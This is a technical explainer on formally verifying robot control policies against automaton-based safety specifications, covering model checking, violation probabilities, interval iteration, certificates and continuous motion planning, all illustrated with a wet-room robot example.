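# Formal verification of control policies against automaton safety specifications when the model is known

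## Policies, models and safety automata

Formal verification of a control policy uses exhaustive mathematical analysis to decide whether a robot or software agent that follows the policy can ever break a given safety rule, or to compute how likely it is to do so. Unlike testing, which covers only the runs that somebody tried, verification covers every run that a model of the agent's surroundings allows. It requires a precise description of how the surroundings behave and what counts as breaking the rule, and the answer is only as good as that description. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, states that provable guarantees concern the model and not the actual system.

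### States, actions and policies

A *state* describes everything at a given moment that affects what can happen next. For a cleaning robot, it might be just the room the robot is in. An *action* is something the agent can choose to do in a state. The simplest kind of model is a *transition system*, which lists the states that can follow each state under each action. An action may have several possible outcomes, which lets modellers represent things the agent does not control, such as wind or another driver, without specifying how likely each outcome is.

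A *Markov decision process* (MDP) adds the likelihoods. It has a finite set of states S, an initial state s₀, a set of actions A, and a function P(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of moving to s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. For each state and action, these probabilities sum to 1. "Markov" means that the probabilities are assumed to depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state. In machine learning, an MDP usually also includes a numerical reward for each step. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) omits the reward from its definition because reward doesn't affect whether the agent can break a rule.

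A *control policy* is a rule that picks the next action. In general, it is a function from finite histories s₀s₁…sₙ to actions, so the choice may depend on the whole past. A *memoryless* policy depends only on the current state, which is enough for a car at a traffic light. In an example from Wongpiromsarn and colleagues, a car at a junction with stop signs needs some memory because it has to keep count of the cars that arrived before it. Fixing the policy in an MDP leaves only random transitions, and the result is a *Markov chain*.

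Take a robot that starts in a hall. Its safety rule is that a robot that has been in the wet room must not enter the carpet before visiting the dryer. Under its policy it moves with these probabilities:

| From | to wet room | to dryer | to carpet |
|---|---|---|---|
| hall | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| wet room | 0.5 (stays) | 0.4 | 0.1 (slips) |
| dryer | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The run ends at the carpet, but most definitions in this field concern infinite sequences. A run that stops is usually extended by repeating its last state forever, as in *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985). The policy picks one action in each place, and the table gives the probabilities under those actions. If the robot had a second action in the wet room, such as creeping along the wall, the table would need another row for it.

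The rule mentions the wet room, the dryer and the carpet, but not the hall. *Labels* connect the model to the rule. A labelling function L assigns to each state the set of facts that hold in it, so L(hall) is empty, L(wet room) = {wet}, L(dryer) = {dryer} and L(carpet) = {carpet}. A run through the building produces a sequence of labels, called its *trace*, and the rule applies only to the trace. This keeps rules short even when models are large. *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues, 2026) describes an underwater vehicle whose state combines its own position, the position of a school of fish and whose turn it is to move. Three labels (shipwreck, fish and coral reefs) are enough to state its mission.

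### Bad prefixes

"Safety" has a narrower meaning in verification than in everyday use. A *safety specification* is a rule whose every violation can be detected after finitely many steps. *Model Checking of Safety Properties* (Kupferman and Vardi, 2010) formalizes this using *bad prefixes*. A finite sequence x of labels is a bad prefix if xy violates the rule for every infinite continuation y. A rule is a safety specification exactly when every infinite trace that violates it starts with a bad prefix.

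For the robot, the sequence ∅, {wet}, {carpet} is a bad prefix, since drying off afterwards does not undo a wet carpet. The shorter sequence ∅, {wet} is not a bad prefix, because it has a harmless continuation. Whether a sequence is a bad prefix depends on the rule, not the model. If somebody unplugged the dryer and the floor sloped towards the carpet, the robot in the wet room could no longer avoid breaking the rule, but it would not yet have broken it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before the edge. Safety games, which treat the surroundings as an opponent, use both the model and the rule to find the points after which a violation is unavoidable.

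A rule that something good eventually happens, such as "the robot eventually reaches the dryer", has no bad prefix, because however long the robot takes, it may still get there. Alpern and Schneider defined a *liveness* property as one where every finite sequence has some continuation that satisfies it. They also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so a single everyday instruction may well contain both. An observer can identify the moment a safety property is violated, but can never do so for a liveness property. Safety rules alone can't require progress, so a robot that never leaves the hall satisfies the carpet rule.

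The simplest safety specifications are *invariants*, conditions that each state must meet on its own. Alshiekh and colleagues mention a water tank whose level should never fall below one litre. Their other example, a valve that must stay open for at least three seconds whenever it opens, is a safety specification too, but no single snapshot of the valve settles whether the controller has obeyed it. The carpet rule is of this richer kind, as three runs show:

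- hall, carpet: allowed
- hall, wet room, carpet: a violation
- hall, wet room, dryer, carpet: allowed

All three runs end on the carpet. Adding the carpet to a list of forbidden states would reject the two harmless runs along with the bad one, and leaving it off would let the bad run pass. Whether the carpet is safe to enter depends on where the robot has been. On this particular floor plan, it would be enough to forbid the single step from the wet room to the carpet. That would no longer work if there were a corridor between the two rooms with a second door to the hall, because the robot's presence in the corridor does not determine whether its wheels are wet.

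### The safety automaton

The list of rooms lacks a little memory. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues study nearly the same rule in a grid world, where a robot that has stepped on a water tile must visit a drying tile before it recharges. They count two bits of history: whether the robot is wet, and whether it has ever recharged while wet. Once it has recharged while wet, it no longer matters whether it is wet now. That leaves three situations, which a machine with three states can tell apart.

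A *deterministic safety automaton* consists of a finite set of states Q, an initial state q₀, an alphabet Σ whose letters are sets of facts, a transition function δ: Q × Σ → Q, and a bad state that has no way out. "Deterministic" means that δ gives exactly one next state for each state and letter, so each history puts the automaton in one definite state. On a trace σ₀σ₁σ₂… the automaton moves from q₀ to q₁ = δ(q₀, σ₀), then to q₂ = δ(q₁, σ₁), and so on. The trace satisfies the specification if and only if the automaton never enters the bad state. For the robot, with "dry" as the initial state:

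| Automaton state | reads ∅ | reads {wet} | reads {dryer} | reads {carpet} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dry | dry | wet | dry | dry |
| wet | wet | wet | dry | **bad** |
| bad | bad | bad | bad | bad |

The column for {carpet} holds the whole point. The same label leaves a dry robot's record clean and condemns a wet one. On the run hall, wet room, wet room, carpet, the automaton starts in "dry", stays there after the hall, moves to "wet", stays in "wet", and ends in "bad". (Three facts make eight possible letters, but no place in the building carries two labels, so one may fill in the other four columns at will.)

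Authors use different conventions to express the same safety specification. Alshiekh and colleagues mark the safe states, and a trace is good if it stays among them. In *Automata-based properties*, an Oxford lecture, Parker (2011) uses an automaton that accepts the bad prefixes, so acceptance means the robot has broken the rule.

A finite automaton cannot express every safety specification. Parker's example "at most 2 failures occur" needs four states, for zero, one, two and more than two failures. But suppose a robot must never have delivered more parcels than it has collected. This is a safety specification because every violation can be detected at a definite moment, yet no finite automaton can track the difference between the two counts, since it can grow without bound. Srivathsan (2015), in *Regular properties*, gives an abstract version of this example. If the number of parcels the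 robot can hold is capped, a finite automaton is enough.

### Writing rules in temporal logic

Long rules are tedious to draw as automata by hand, but they can be written in *linear temporal logic* (LTL), a formal language whose use for specifications goes back to Amir Pnueli in 1977. Its formulas combine facts with "and", "or" and "not" and with operators on time: X (next), G (always), F (eventually) and U (until). The formula p U q holds on a trace if q holds at some moment and p holds at every moment before it. The weaker formula p W q also holds if p holds forever, even if q never does. The carpet rule is G(wet → (¬carpet W dryer)): whenever the robot is in the wet room, it must stay off the carpet until it reaches the dryer, or forever if it never does. With U in place of W, the formula would also require the robot to reach the dryer eventually. This is a liveness requirement, because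 a robot that stayed in the wet room forever would violate it, but at no particular moment. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) uses U to translate an instruction that bars a robot from parking lot 2, each time it has been at street 5, until it gets to house 4. The resulting formula is therefore not a safety specification, although the instruction resembles the carpet rule.

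Such mistakes are common enough that researchers have catalogued patterns for avoiding them. *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot told to visit the kitchen and then the office. An expert might write F(kitchen ∧ F office), which still lets the robot enter the office first, as long as it returns there after visiting the kitchen. The correct formula adds ¬office U kitchen. The paper derives 22 reusable patterns from 245 mission requirements in the robotics literature, and these patterns cover 1,154 of the 1,251 formal specifications collected afterwards. A catalogue cannot supply a rule that the user forgets to mention. In the running example of *L*LM* (2024), a variant of the wet-robot grid world, the written instructions omit the drying rule, and the learning algorithm has to infer it from demonstrations in which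 the robot takes a detour.

Algorithms translate LTL safety formulas into automata, but Kupferman and Vardi show that an automaton that recognises all of a formula's bad prefixes can be doubly exponential in the formula's length. For the formulas people naturally write, they found that an automaton that catches at least one bad prefix of every violating trace is enough for a yes-or-no check, and its size is only singly exponential.

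### Checking, synthesis and correction at runtime

Algorithms can use a model and a safety automaton for different tasks. One is *checking*, in which the algorithm takes a finished policy and either confirms that no run under it reaches the bad state or returns a run that does. If the model has probabilities, the algorithm can compute the *violation probability*, the chance that a run under the policy reaches the bad state. Checking works on the product, a larger model that tracks the robot's location and the automaton's state together.

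*Synthesis* starts without a policy, and the algorithm must either construct one that satisfies the specification or show that none exists. This is more ambitious than checking a given policy, and a negative answer is stronger because it rules out every policy the model permits rather than just one.

*Runtime correction* keeps an existing policy, perhaps an uninterpretable neural network, and adds a shield that blocks or replaces unsafe actions as they come up. The safety guarantee then applies to the policy and the shield together. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that a policy trained behind a shield that overrides its choices may still select unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training.

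As it stands, the wet-room robot example only involves checking, because the robot has one action in each place, which leaves no policy to synthesize or correct. A shield could not prevent the slip, since the slip is a chance outcome of the action rather than a choice. The shield would need an alternative earlier, such as a different action in the hall that avoids the wet room.

### What it means to know the model

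In the strongest sense, a known model is one with exact transition probabilities, so the probability of a violation also has an exact value. That value is correct only if the transition probabilities are, including the 0.1 probability of a slip, which presumably has to be estimated by observing robots.

A weaker reading requires knowing only which transitions are possible. The robot's table keeps its pattern of zero and non-zero entries but loses the numbers, so it shows whether an event can happen but not how likely it is. For safety specifications, both readings give the same answer about whether a violation can happen. A violation is complete after finitely many steps, and in a finite model any finite run along possible transitions has positive probability, so a violation is possible exactly when its probability is positive. The robot can therefore break its rule whether the slip has probability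 0.1 or one in a billion. For liveness specifications, the two readings can give different answers. A robot that stays in the wet room forever follows only possible transitions, but the probability of staying n times in a row is 0.5ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows. "A robot in the wet room eventually leaves" therefore fails without the probabilities but holds with probability 1 when they are included.

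When even the possible transitions are too many to list or known only roughly, as is often the case, engineers can use a cautious *abstraction*, a simpler model that allows everything the real process can do and perhaps more. Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The outflow is between 0 and 1 litre per second, and the inflow is between 1 and 2 while the valve is open. Engineers can work out whether the tank might overflow without knowing the exact flows or how the heater's energy use depends on the water level. If no behaviour in the abstraction breaks the rule, the real tank can't break it either. A violation in the abstraction doesn't prove that the real tank can break the rule, because it may come from behaviour that the tank never shows.

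All of this depends on the model including every transition that can actually occur. Suppose the wet room has a back door to the hall that the modeller assumed was locked, but someone props it open. The automaton would still correctly classify the run hall, wet room, hall, carpet as a violation, but a proof about the model would not cover that run because the model does not contain it.

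## Checking a fixed policy by model checking, from the 1980s

Model checking is an automatic, exhaustive search of a finite model for behaviour that breaks a specification. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States and Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis in France introduced it independently around 1981. The older approach was to prove a system correct by annotating it with assertions and applying proof rules to them. Kupferman and Vardi note that such proofs are less sensitive to the size of the system but take the user a lot of work. A model checker needs only a finite model, a specification and, when checking a control policy, the policy itself.

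### The induced Markov chain

Fixing a memoryless policy π in an MDP gives the *induced Markov chain*, whose transition probabilities are

Pπ(s, s′) = P(s, π(s), s′).

For the wet-room robot, the table of moves is already this chain. The policy can be written in any form, because the program only needs its action in each state. If the policy is a neural network, the program can run the network once per state, provided there are few enough states.

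If a policy has memory, the memory has to be added to the state. For example, a car that counts earlier arrivals at a junction may act differently in the same physical state depending on the count, so the state has to include the count. The chain stays finite if the memory is finite, but a policy that depends on the whole history can produce an infinite chain, because each history may need its own state.

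### The product

The states of the *product* are pairs (s, q) of a state of the chain and a state of the automaton, and its transition probabilities are

P′((s, q), (s′, q′)) = Pπ(s, s′) if q′ = δ(q, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise.

The robot moves as before, and the automaton reads the label of each place the robot enters. The product starts in (s₀, δ(q₀, L(s₀))) because the automaton also reads the label of the starting place. In the robot example, this initial state is (hall, dry).

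Four places and three automaton states make twelve pairs, but the robot can reach only five of them:

| Product state | Next states and their probabilities |
|---|---|
| (hall, dry) | (wet room, wet) 0.2, (carpet, dry) 0.8 |
| (wet room, wet) | (wet room, wet) 0.5, (dryer, dry) 0.4, (carpet, **bad**) 0.1 |
| (dryer, dry) | (carpet, dry) 1 |
| (carpet, dry) | (carpet, dry) 1 |
| (carpet, **bad**) | (carpet, **bad**) 1 |

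The carpet now appears twice, once for a robot that arrived dry and once for a robot that arrived wet. The rule about the robot's history has become a rule about single states, which forbids entering any state whose second part is "bad". Parker points out that the automaton does not change the probabilities. It is deterministic, so each path through the chain corresponds to exactly one path through the product, with the same probability.

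### Searching for a violation

To check whether a violation is possible, the program explores the product from its initial state. It keeps a list of states to process, adds each new successor, and records which state it came from. When the program reaches a bad state, it follows these records backwards and prints the run that led there. For the robot, the run is hall, wet room, carpet. If the program processes states in the order it found them, the first counterexample is a shortest one.

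If the list runs out before the search finds a bad state, the policy can never break the rule in this model. Suppose a mat in the wet room prevents slipping, so the robot stays with probability 0.6 and reaches the dryer with probability 0.4. The search then ends after four states. These states form a proof that the policy is safe, because they include the initial state, none of them is bad, and no transition leads out of them. Anyone can check these three conditions without trusting the program that ran the search.

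The search is this simple only because the rule is a safety specification. Kupferman and Vardi explain that model checkers for general LTL formulas look for a bad cycle, a loop that a run could repeat forever, and that this search is often infeasible on large models. For a safety specification, the checker only needs a reachability search to find a bad prefix. The user also gets a finite error trace, which is usually easier to understand than an infinite one.

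### Computing the violation probability

Knowing that the robot can ruin the carpet is less useful than knowing how often it will. Let x(s, q) be the probability of eventually reaching a bad state from (s, q). Three rules determine it:

- x(s, q) = 1 if q is bad.
- x(s, q) = 0 if no bad state is reachable from (s, q).
- Otherwise x(s, q) = Σ P(s, π(s), s′) · x(s′, δ(q, L(s′))), summed over all next states s′.

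The third rule averages the risk of the next states, weighted by how likely each one is. The second rule is needed because a robot that has arrived dry on the carpet stays there, so the third rule would give x = 1 · x, which every number satisfies. Before any arithmetic, a backward search from the bad states finds every state that can reach them. From (carpet, bad) it finds (wet room, wet) and (hall, dry), so the two remaining states get the value 0.

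That leaves two unknowns. In the wet room,

x = 0.5x + 0.4 · 0 + 0.1 · 1,

so 0.5x = 0.1 and x = 0.2. From the hall, the violation probability is 0.2 · 0.2 + 0.8 · 0 = 0.04. One run in 25 ends with a wet robot on the carpet. The chance of a slip in any single step is only 0.1, but the robot may spend several steps in the wet room, and each of them is another opportunity to slip.

Parker gives an example where testing would be of little use. A device tries to complete a task, and each step of an attempt succeeds with probability 0.98, fails with probability 0.01 and leaves the attempt unfinished with probability 0.01. After a failure, the device tries again. The rule allows at most two failures. An attempt ends in failure with probability 0.01/0.99 = 1/99, so three failures occur with probability (1/99)³, about one in a million. A tester could easily run the device a hundred thousand times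 without seeing a violation, but can get the probability straight away by solving the equations.

Engineers seldom write these equations by hand. Two widely used *probabilistic model checkers* are PRISM, by Marta Kwiatkowska, Gethin Norman and Dave Parker, and Storm, an open-source tool about ten years old. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual workflow. The user describes the model in a compact language or in Python, the tool expands the description into states and transitions, and a solver computes the requested probability. The user must make sure the expansion ends, since an unbounded counter would keep producing new states. The paper's example is a children's board game in which players must pick all the fruit before a raven reaches the orchard.

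### From a given policy to the safest one

A small change to the equations turns the check into a search for a policy. Instead of using the action π(s), the program takes the minimum over all available actions:

x(s, q) = minₐ Σ P(s, a, s′) · x(s′, δ(q, L(s′))).

Suppose the robot can also creep along the wall of the wet room. Creeping halves the chance of a slip to 0.05 per step, but the robot stays in the room with probability 0.85 and reaches the dryer with probability 0.1. If the robot always creeps, its violation probability satisfies x = 0.85x + 0.05, which gives 1/3, compared with 0.2 for the original action. Creeping is worse, despite the lower risk per step, because the robot spends much longer on the wet floor. The equation x = min(0.5x + 0.1, 0.85x + 0.05) has the solution 0.2, and the original action attains the minimum.

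*Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses such minimum values to grade individual actions. It defines the risk of a state as the smallest violation probability any policy can achieve within a given number of steps. The risk of an action is the average risk of the states it leads to. Without a step limit, creeping has a risk of 0.85 · 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.22, the violation probability if the robot creeps once and then behaves as safely as possible. A shield can compare these risks with a threshold to decide which actions to allow.

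Taking the maximum instead gives the worst-case violation probability, which is 1/3 from the wet room and about 0.067 from the hall. The maximum is useful when the policy is only partly fixed, for instance because a human operator may switch between the two actions at will. Whatever the operator does, the violation probability from the hall lies between 0.04 and 0.067.

When the robot has a choice of actions, the equations can have more than one solution. For example, if it can wait in the hall indefinitely, the equation for the hall becomes x(hall) = min(0.04, x(hall)), and every number from 0 to 0.04 satisfies it. The correct value is the smallest, 0, because a robot that waits forever never touches the carpet. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) states the general result that the probability of reaching a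 set of states is always the *least* solution of such equations. An algorithm that returns any other solution gives a wrong answer, even though that solution satisfies every equation.

### State explosion

The basic search takes time proportional to the number of states and transitions in the product. A model with n yes-or-no variables can have 2ⁿ states, so twenty doors that may be open or shut give about a million states, and thirty give about a billion. Researchers call this growth *state explosion*. In the board game, Volk and colleagues get 90 states with two kinds of fruit, two pieces of each and a raven two steps away. The full game, with four kinds and four pieces of each, has about 22,500. The fruit left on the trees alone allows 5⁴ = 625 combinations, and the raven's position and the last throw of the dice multiply that number.

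The automaton can also be very large. Suppose parcels carry n-bit tags and a robot must obey the rule "the first tag you read after the bell must be one you have not read before". The automaton has to remember which of the 2ⁿ tags have already appeared. There are 2^(2ⁿ) possible sets of tags, which is 256 for three-bit tags and a 309-digit number for ten-bit tags. Kupferman and Vardi use a language of this kind, which an LTL formula of length quadratic in n can describe, to prove that no construction avoids doubly exponential growth in general. An automaton for all bad prefixes of a formula of length m may need 2^(2^Ω(√m)) states.

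Their smaller automata, which catch only one bad prefix of each violating trace, are less useful for computing probabilities. These automata are nondeterministic, meaning that the same label can lead to several automaton states, so a product built from one would contain branches with no probability attached. Parker's construction therefore requires a deterministic automaton, and making a nondeterministic one deterministic can increase its size exponentially. This matters little for a rule as short as the carpet rule, because its automaton at most triples the number of states, and the model of the surroundings is a larger concern.

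*Symbolic* methods save memory by storing sets of states instead of individual ones. The standard data structure is the *binary decision diagram* (BDD), a graph of yes-or-no tests in which identical parts appear only once. A BDD needs only one test to represent the set of all states in which door 1 is open, whether the model has ten doors or a hundred. The search starts with the set of initial states and repeatedly computes the successors of a whole set at once, so one operation can cover billions of states. The savings depend on how regular the sets are. An irregular set can need a BDD about as large as the list it replaces, and Kupferman and Vardi concede that "even clever symbolic methods" often fail on systems of practical size.

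When an exhaustive search is infeasible, a partial one may still find violations. *Bounded model checking* encodes whether a run can reach a bad state within k steps as a propositional formula, which a solver then tries to satisfy. Any solution is a counterexample. If there is none, the policy is safe for k steps, but it may be unsafe after that unless k is large enough to cover every reachable state.

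### When value iteration stops too early

A line of algebra solves the two equations of the wet-room robot, but for a model with millions of states, most tools use *value iteration*. It starts with the value 1 at bad states and 0 everywhere else, and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the equations. In the wet room this gives 0, 0.1, 0.15, 0.175, 0.1875, approaching 0.2. The value after n rounds is the probability that the robot slips within n steps.

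The values approach the true probability without reaching it, so the program has to decide when to stop. For years, tools stopped once two successive values differed by less than some small threshold, typically 10⁻⁶. This works for the wet-room robot, but it fails if the floor is so sticky that in each step the robot slips onto the carpet with probability one in ten million, reaches the dryer with the same probability, and otherwise stays put. The two exits are equally likely, so the violation probability is 0.5. Value iteration starts at 0, moves to 0.0000001, and stops because the change is below the threshold, so the tool reports a risk of one in ten million instead of one in two.

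With a threshold on the relative change, the program would run for about 900,000 rounds and stop near 0.083, which is better but still wrong. Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025) note in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* that the error can be arbitrarily large for any threshold, with either criterion. Value iteration from 0 approaches the violation probability from below, so stopping early makes a policy look safer than it is.

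The same update works well in reinforcement learning because algorithms there usually discount the future, which makes each update shrink the remaining error by a fixed factor. Verification doesn't discount the future, so a wet robot on the carpet counts the same after a thousand steps as after two. Without a discount, how fast the error shrinks depends on the model, and it can be very slow.

### Bounds from both sides

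*Interval iteration*, which Serge Haddad and Benjamin Monmege proposed in 2014, adds a second sequence that starts at 1 and comes down. For the wet-room robot, with the value 0 already fixed at the states from which no bad state is reachable, the two sequences are:

| Round | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.175 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.1875 | 0.25 |

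The lower bound is the probability that a run has already ended badly, and the upper bound is the probability that it has not yet reached the dryer. The true value lies between them, so the program can safely stop once the gap is small enough. Here the gap halves in each round and falls below 10⁻⁶ after 20 rounds. On the sticky floor this would take about 69 million rounds, but the program would report how far it had got.

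When the model offers a choice of actions, the upper bound can stop above the true value. The robot that may wait in the hall has a minimum violation probability of 0, but its upper bound stops falling at 0.04 because 0.04 also solves the equation. Interval iteration must therefore first find groups of states in which some policy can remain forever. When minimising risk, it merges the groups that are not already bad into a single state with the value 0.

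Other researchers have tried to reach sound bounds in fewer rounds. In *Sound Value Iteration*, Quatmann and Katoen (2018) found their variant a reasonable alternative to interval iteration on a large set of benchmarks. Such algorithms are easy to get wrong. According to Kohlen and colleagues, the published pseudocode for sound value iteration contains an omission that shows up on only one of the 78 models in the field's standard benchmark collection.

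Rounding is a separate source of error. Computers usually store probabilities as 64-bit binary floating-point numbers, which cannot represent 0.1 or 0.2 exactly. Even a tiny error can change a yes-or-no answer. If a regulation permits a violation probability of at most 0.04, the wet-room robot complies because its probability is exactly 0.04, but a computed value of 0.04000000000000001 would make it fail. *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Hartmanns, 2021) addresses this problem for the iterative algorithms that scale to large models. The method rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so rounding can widen the interval but never exclude the true value.

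Even correct bounds cannot settle a case in which the limit equals the true violation probability, because the interval always contains numbers on both sides of the limit. Rational arithmetic can settle it because it stores 0.1 as 1/10 and gives a violation probability of exactly 1/25, but the fractions can grow very long in large models.

*The Revised Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms* (Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues, 2026) compares floating-point and exact versions of the main algorithms in Storm and in mcsta, another probabilistic model checker. Besides value iteration, it tests *policy iteration*, which repeatedly solves the equations for one policy and then improves it, and *linear programming*, which passes all the equations to a general optimisation solver. No algorithm was best everywhere, even though linear programming runs in polynomial time and the other two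 can take exponential time. The paper recommends a sound form of value iteration as a default. It also presents a simple family of MDPs on which every floating-point linear-programming solver, including the commercial ones, returns wrong results. Anyone who wants a guarantee therefore needs to know which algorithm and which arithmetic produced the result.

### Checking the checker

The implementation of a sound algorithm can still contain programming errors, so Kohlen and colleagues proved the program itself correct in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant in which a small trusted core checks every step. Their proof runs from the mathematical definition of an MDP down to low-level code for interval iteration with safe rounding. They put this code into mcsta and ran it on 49 benchmark instances with between a million and a hundred million states. Every instance finished within the ten-minute limit,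 and the verified code was about as fast as the hand-written versions.

Those times cover only the iteration. Code that nobody had fully verified built the model and merged groups of states beforehand. The theorem guarantees only that the two bounds are correct, not that they end up close together, although they always did in the experiments.

Chatterjee and colleagues took a different route, which leaves the model checker unverified and has it produce a *certificate* along with each answer. For an upper bound on a violation probability, the certificate is just a number x(s, q) for every state. Its validity takes one round of arithmetic to check. Put the numbers into the right-hand side of the equations and make sure that no result exceeds the number it started from. For the wet-room robot, take 0.25 for the wet room, 0.05 for the hall, 1 for the bad state and 0 for the others:

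- wet room: 0.5 · 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.225, which is at most 0.25
- hall: 0.2 · 0.25 = 0.05, which is at most 0.05

This proves that the violation probability from the hall is at most 0.05. Value iteration's estimates start below the certified numbers, and no round of updates can raise them above, so their limit, the true probability, can't exceed the certified numbers. A false claim of 0.15 for the wet room would fail the test, because 0.5 · 0.15 + 0.1 = 0.175, which is more than 0.15. The four states used to prove the robot safe on its non-slip mat are a simple case of the same idea, with the value 0 at each state.

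A lower bound on the probability of violation needs extra evidence. A robot that stays dry on the carpet satisfies x = x for any x, so the arithmetic alone does not rule out a violation probability of 1. The certificate therefore also includes a number of steps for each state, which shows that a bad state can be reached. A safety guarantee depends on the upper bound, which is easier to certify.

In the experiments, Storm solved and certified 396 of 447 benchmark instances, with 15 minutes and 16 gigabytes of memory for each. Models with up to 100,000 states usually took less than a minute, while those with more than ten million usually ran out of time. With exact policy iteration, producing the certificate typically took at most twice as long as computing the answer alone. Ordinary interval iteration, with the usual rounding, produced many certificates that failed the check, which suggests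 that floating-point errors matter in practice. Chatterjee and colleagues also found bugs in their own additions to Storm by checking certificates.

A second program, proved correct in Isabelle/HOL, checks the certificates independently. It usually takes no more than 30 seconds for models with up to about a million states, and most of that time is spent reading the files. When only the initial state matters, a weaker kind of certificate, called a *Farkas certificate*, is enough. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) explains that Farkas certificates establish one given bound at that state instead of bounds for all states.

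Neither approach is clearly better. Kohlen and colleagues acknowledge that certificates let programmers improve the model checker without redoing a proof, and that a certificate checker should be simpler to verify than a solver. But the certificate checker has to read the entire model, which may limit its speed, and their verified solver handled larger models than the certificate approach did.

Chatterjee and colleagues leave certificates for symbolic probabilistic model checking to future work. *iSMC* (2026) uses an interactive protocol for a BDD-based model checker, in which a verifier tests the claimed results at randomly chosen values. The verifier always accepts a correct claim, but may accept a false one with a small probability. It can reduce this probability by calculating in a larger finite number system.

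Both the verified solver and the certificate checker start from a list of states and transition probabilities. Unverified software still translates the engineer's description into that list, so a mistake in that translation would lead to a valid proof about the wrong model.

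## Plans for robots with continuous motion, from 2005

The wet-room robot jumps from room to room, so a model checker only needs a list of the possible jumps. A physical robot passes through infinitely many positions between rooms and cannot stop instantly. Even a correct proof about the jumps does not rule out that it will take a corner too fast and slide onto the carpet. A finite check therefore needs a second proof that the robot can carry out each step of the finite model without breaking the rule while moving. Robotics researchers began to supply such proofs in 2005. Most of their work is synthesis, in which an algorithm builds a control policy (called a *controller* in this literature) together with a proof that the policy obeys the specification.

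### Dividing the floor into cells

*Discrete Abstractions for Robot Motion Planning and Control in Polygonal Environments* (Belta, Isler and Pappas, 2005) divides a polygonal floor into triangles and treats each triangle as a state of a finite model, with transitions between triangles that share an edge. For each transition, the method computes a rule that sets the robot's velocity from its position so that the robot leaves the first triangle through the shared edge.

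Triangles make such rules easy to find, because a few inequalities on the velocities at the three corners are enough to guarantee how the robot moves throughout the triangle. The velocity at any other point is a weighted average of the corner velocities, with weights that vary linearly across the triangle. If the velocities at both ends of an edge point into the triangle, so does the velocity at every point between them, and the robot cannot leave through that edge. If all three corner velocities have a component towards the exit edge, the robot keeps getting closer to it and arrives in finite time. If the corner velocities are within the speed limit, so is the velocity everywhere in the triangle.

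*Temporal Logic Motion Planning for Mobile Robots* (Fainekos, Kress-Gazit and Pappas, 2005) uses a model checker to find a sequence of such cells that satisfies an LTL formula. The rules for the individual cells then turn the sequence into continuous motion that satisfies the same formula.

A second paper from the same year, *Hybrid Controllers for Path Planning* by Fainekos, Kress-Gazit and Pappas, deals with robots that stray from the plan. Its example is a floor with holes, cut into 98 triangles, on which the robot must visit four areas in any order. The automaton has 16 states, one for each possible set of areas already visited, and the product has 1,569. In the simulation, the robot's position is deliberately read too rarely, so the controller misses some crossings between triangles. Each time the robot turns up in an unexpected triangle, the controller keeps the current automaton state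 and plans the rest of the task from there instead of starting again. The proof covers any finite number of displacements, as long as none breaks the rule by itself.

### A robot with momentum

In both of these papers by Fainekos and colleagues, the controller sets the robot's velocity directly. This is a fair description of a slow robot, but a fast one needs time and distance to turn. Fainekos, Girard and colleagues (2009), in *Temporal logic motion planning for dynamic robots*, let the controller choose only the acceleration. The robot's position x in the plane obeys

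ẍ = u, with ‖u‖ ≤ u_max,

and the robot starts at rest. Its state now consists of four numbers, two for position and two for velocity.

The method does not divide this four-dimensional space into cells. It plans for an imaginary stand-in with position z, which obeys ż = v with ‖v‖ ≤ v_max and can change direction instantly. The real robot then chases the stand-in, using the acceleration

u = v/2 − ((1 + α)/(4α)) (x − z) − ẋ,

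where α is a positive number that the designer picks. The first term pushes the robot in the direction in which the stand-in is moving, the second pulls it towards the stand-in, and the third acts as a brake.

If the two start at the same point, the distance between them never exceeds 2·v_max. The proof uses a quantity that resembles an energy:

Q = ‖x − z‖² + α‖x − z + 2ẋ‖².

Under the chasing rule, Q changes at the rate −Q − 2(x − z)·v, which is at most √Q (2·v_max − √Q). Once √Q reaches 2·v_max, this rate is no longer positive, so √Q cannot rise past 2·v_max. The distance between robot and stand-in is at most √Q, so the same bound applies to it. This is an *approximate simulation*, meaning that the robot reproduces every motion of the stand-in up to a fixed error.

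The robot must also be able to produce the acceleration that the rule demands. A sufficient condition is

(v_max/2)(1 + |1 − 1/α| + 2/√α) ≤ u_max.

For α = 1, the bracketed term equals 3, so u_max must be at least 1.5·v_max. If the stand-in has a top speed of 0.5 m/s, the robot must be able to accelerate at 0.75 m/s², and it then stays within 1 m of the stand-in.

A larger α lowers the required acceleration, to 1.095·v_max for α = 100, but makes the robot trail further behind the stand-in. When the stand-in moves in a straight line at full speed, the robot settles 2α/(1 + α)·v_max behind it. This distance is v_max for α = 1 and 1.98·v_max for α = 100, just under the bound of 2·v_max.

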